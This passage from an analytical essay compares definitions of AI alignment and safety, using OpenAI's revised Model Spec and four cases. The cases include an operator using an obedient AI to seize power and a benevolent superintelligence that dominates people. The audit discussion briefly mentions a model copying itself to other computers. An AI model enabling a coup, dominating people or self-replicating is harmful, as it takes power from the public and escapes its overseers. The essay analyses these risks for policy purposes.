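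Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything. Misuse and misalignment both have to go against the developer's intent, which leaves a gap that matters a great deal for obedient AI. If the head of an AI company used its model to seize power, and the company is the developer, the developer would have intended the harm, so it would be neither misuse nor misalignment. It wouldn't be a mistake either, and it might not be a structural risk, because changing one person's behaviour could have prevented it.

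Defining "safety" as preventing harm also leaves something out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini admit that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Anyone who thinks living under a kind master is unjust but not harmful would need a word other than "safety" to describe the problem.

### What OpenAI asks for beyond obedience

Companies have to write down what they want from a model, whatever they call it. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

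The new Model Spec has five values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the other four. Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

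A good assistant would do some of this anyway, since most users want the truth. Harm minimisation and care go further, because they protect people who aren't giving the instructions. Human agency could also be a reason against doing what a user asks. For example, writing a man's messages to his girlfriend might not strengthen his ability to speak for himself.

All of this can fit within intent alignment if OpenAI counts as the operator. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models give directions within them, and users give directions within the developers' directions. The boundaries protect the public from users for as long as OpenAI wants them to, but they would offer much less protection if OpenAI wanted to misuse its own models.

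The new values may also make less difference than they seem to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions line by line and found the new one similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a document with five values, because a model needs guidance most when two of them conflict.

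### Four cases

The table compares the definitions on four cases from earlier sections. The tomato harvester had no aims, so its row describes a hypothetical obedient AI with the same effects. For intent, social and full-stack alignment, "pass" means the case is consistent with the AI or society being aligned. The safety column shows whether the case would concern someone trying to reduce harm from AI.

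| | Intent alignment | Social alignment | Full-stack alignment | Safety as harm reduction | Google DeepMind's risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvester | Pass | Unclear, since people disagreed about the costs | Fail, if research served growers and ignored pickers | Yes | Structural |
| Friendly superintelligence | Pass, if its operator wants what it does | Pass, if nearly everyone welcomes it | Fail, if people value governing themselves | Only if domination is a harm | Left for future work |
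| Coup by an operator | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes | Misuse by a user, but no clear place for a developer |
| Worthless application letters | Pass | Fail, if nearly everyone prefers informative letters | Fail, because employers can't find good workers | Yes | Structural |

An obedient AI can pass the test of intent alignment in all four cases. The definition isn't at fault, since it covers only whether the AI tries to do what its user wants, but it would be a mistake to treat a pass as proof that nobody will get hurt.

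The coup shows that social alignment can conflict with intent alignment, because an AI can't satisfy both an operator who wants to seize power and a society that objects. Korinek and Balwit want AI to have both direct and social alignment. That is possible only when the operator wants something society can accept, so it depends on laws that restrain the operator as well as on how engineers build the AI.

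The application letters raise another difficulty, because no single AI could pass the test by behaving differently. If one jobseeker's AI refused to write her letter, employers would still distrust letters in general. Yet employers could end this social failure by setting a short work exercise, without any change to the AI.

The friendly superintelligence is the hardest case for any definition based on what people want. It might look after people so well that they stopped minding its power over them, and it would then count as socially aligned. Pettit's argument about the slave who flatters his master suggests that not minding this power would not make them free. Full-stack alignment handles the case better if people still value self-government when they think about it carefully, but they might not.

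### Weighing the costs

The main drawback of a narrow definition is that people may neglect the harms it leaves out. A company can truthfully say that its model is well aligned while the public takes this to mean that the model is safe. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* lists several such confusions, including the assumption that solving alignment would prevent catastrophe, and points out that all of them make the situation look better than it is. It argues that even perfect alignment would leave the dangers of coups and gradual disempowerment.

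Partial success could make some of these harms worse. People are more willing to give work to an AI that reliably does what they ask, so a moderate improvement in obedience might lead to a large increase in use.

A broad definition has the opposite problem, because it sets a goal that developers can't test before release. A tester can check whether an AI follows instructions by giving it a thousand tasks in an afternoon. But Galdin and Silbert needed data from before and after the arrival of letter-writing AI, along with a mathematical model of the job market, to find out whether the AI had made that market worse. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for evidence like that.

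Intent alignment is also hard to test, which narrows the difference. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this the assurance problem. Developers train a model by trial and error rather than programming its aims, so good behaviour on a thousand tasks doesn't prove that the model is trying to help. But one disobedient act can show that something is wrong, and the developer then knows who should fix it.

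A broad definition makes it less clear who is responsible. If an AI replaces clerks and the country gives them no support, the developer could say the institutions are misaligned, and a minister could say the AI is. Or the developer might accept responsibility for good outcomes and start deciding what those are. An AI company that took on all of social alignment would be making decisions about jobs and elections that voters never authorized it to make.

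These drawbacks favour keeping the terms separate. "Intent alignment" can usefully describe what an AI is trying to do, provided people also say whose intent they mean. "Safety" can cover preventing harm in general. Questions about who should hold power need their own name, such as "legitimacy", because a definition based on harm may miss them. The broad proposals are still useful for judging laws and institutions, even though they are poor tests of a single model.

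This choice of words would matter in practice. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but Jha and colleagues point out that its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish between the ideals they describe. Checking a model for racial bias wouldn't show whether it could copy itself to other computers, and checking that it followed instructions wouldn't show what its operator planned to do with it. If a law requires an "alignment" audit without specifying which kind, a company can choose the one it expects to pass.
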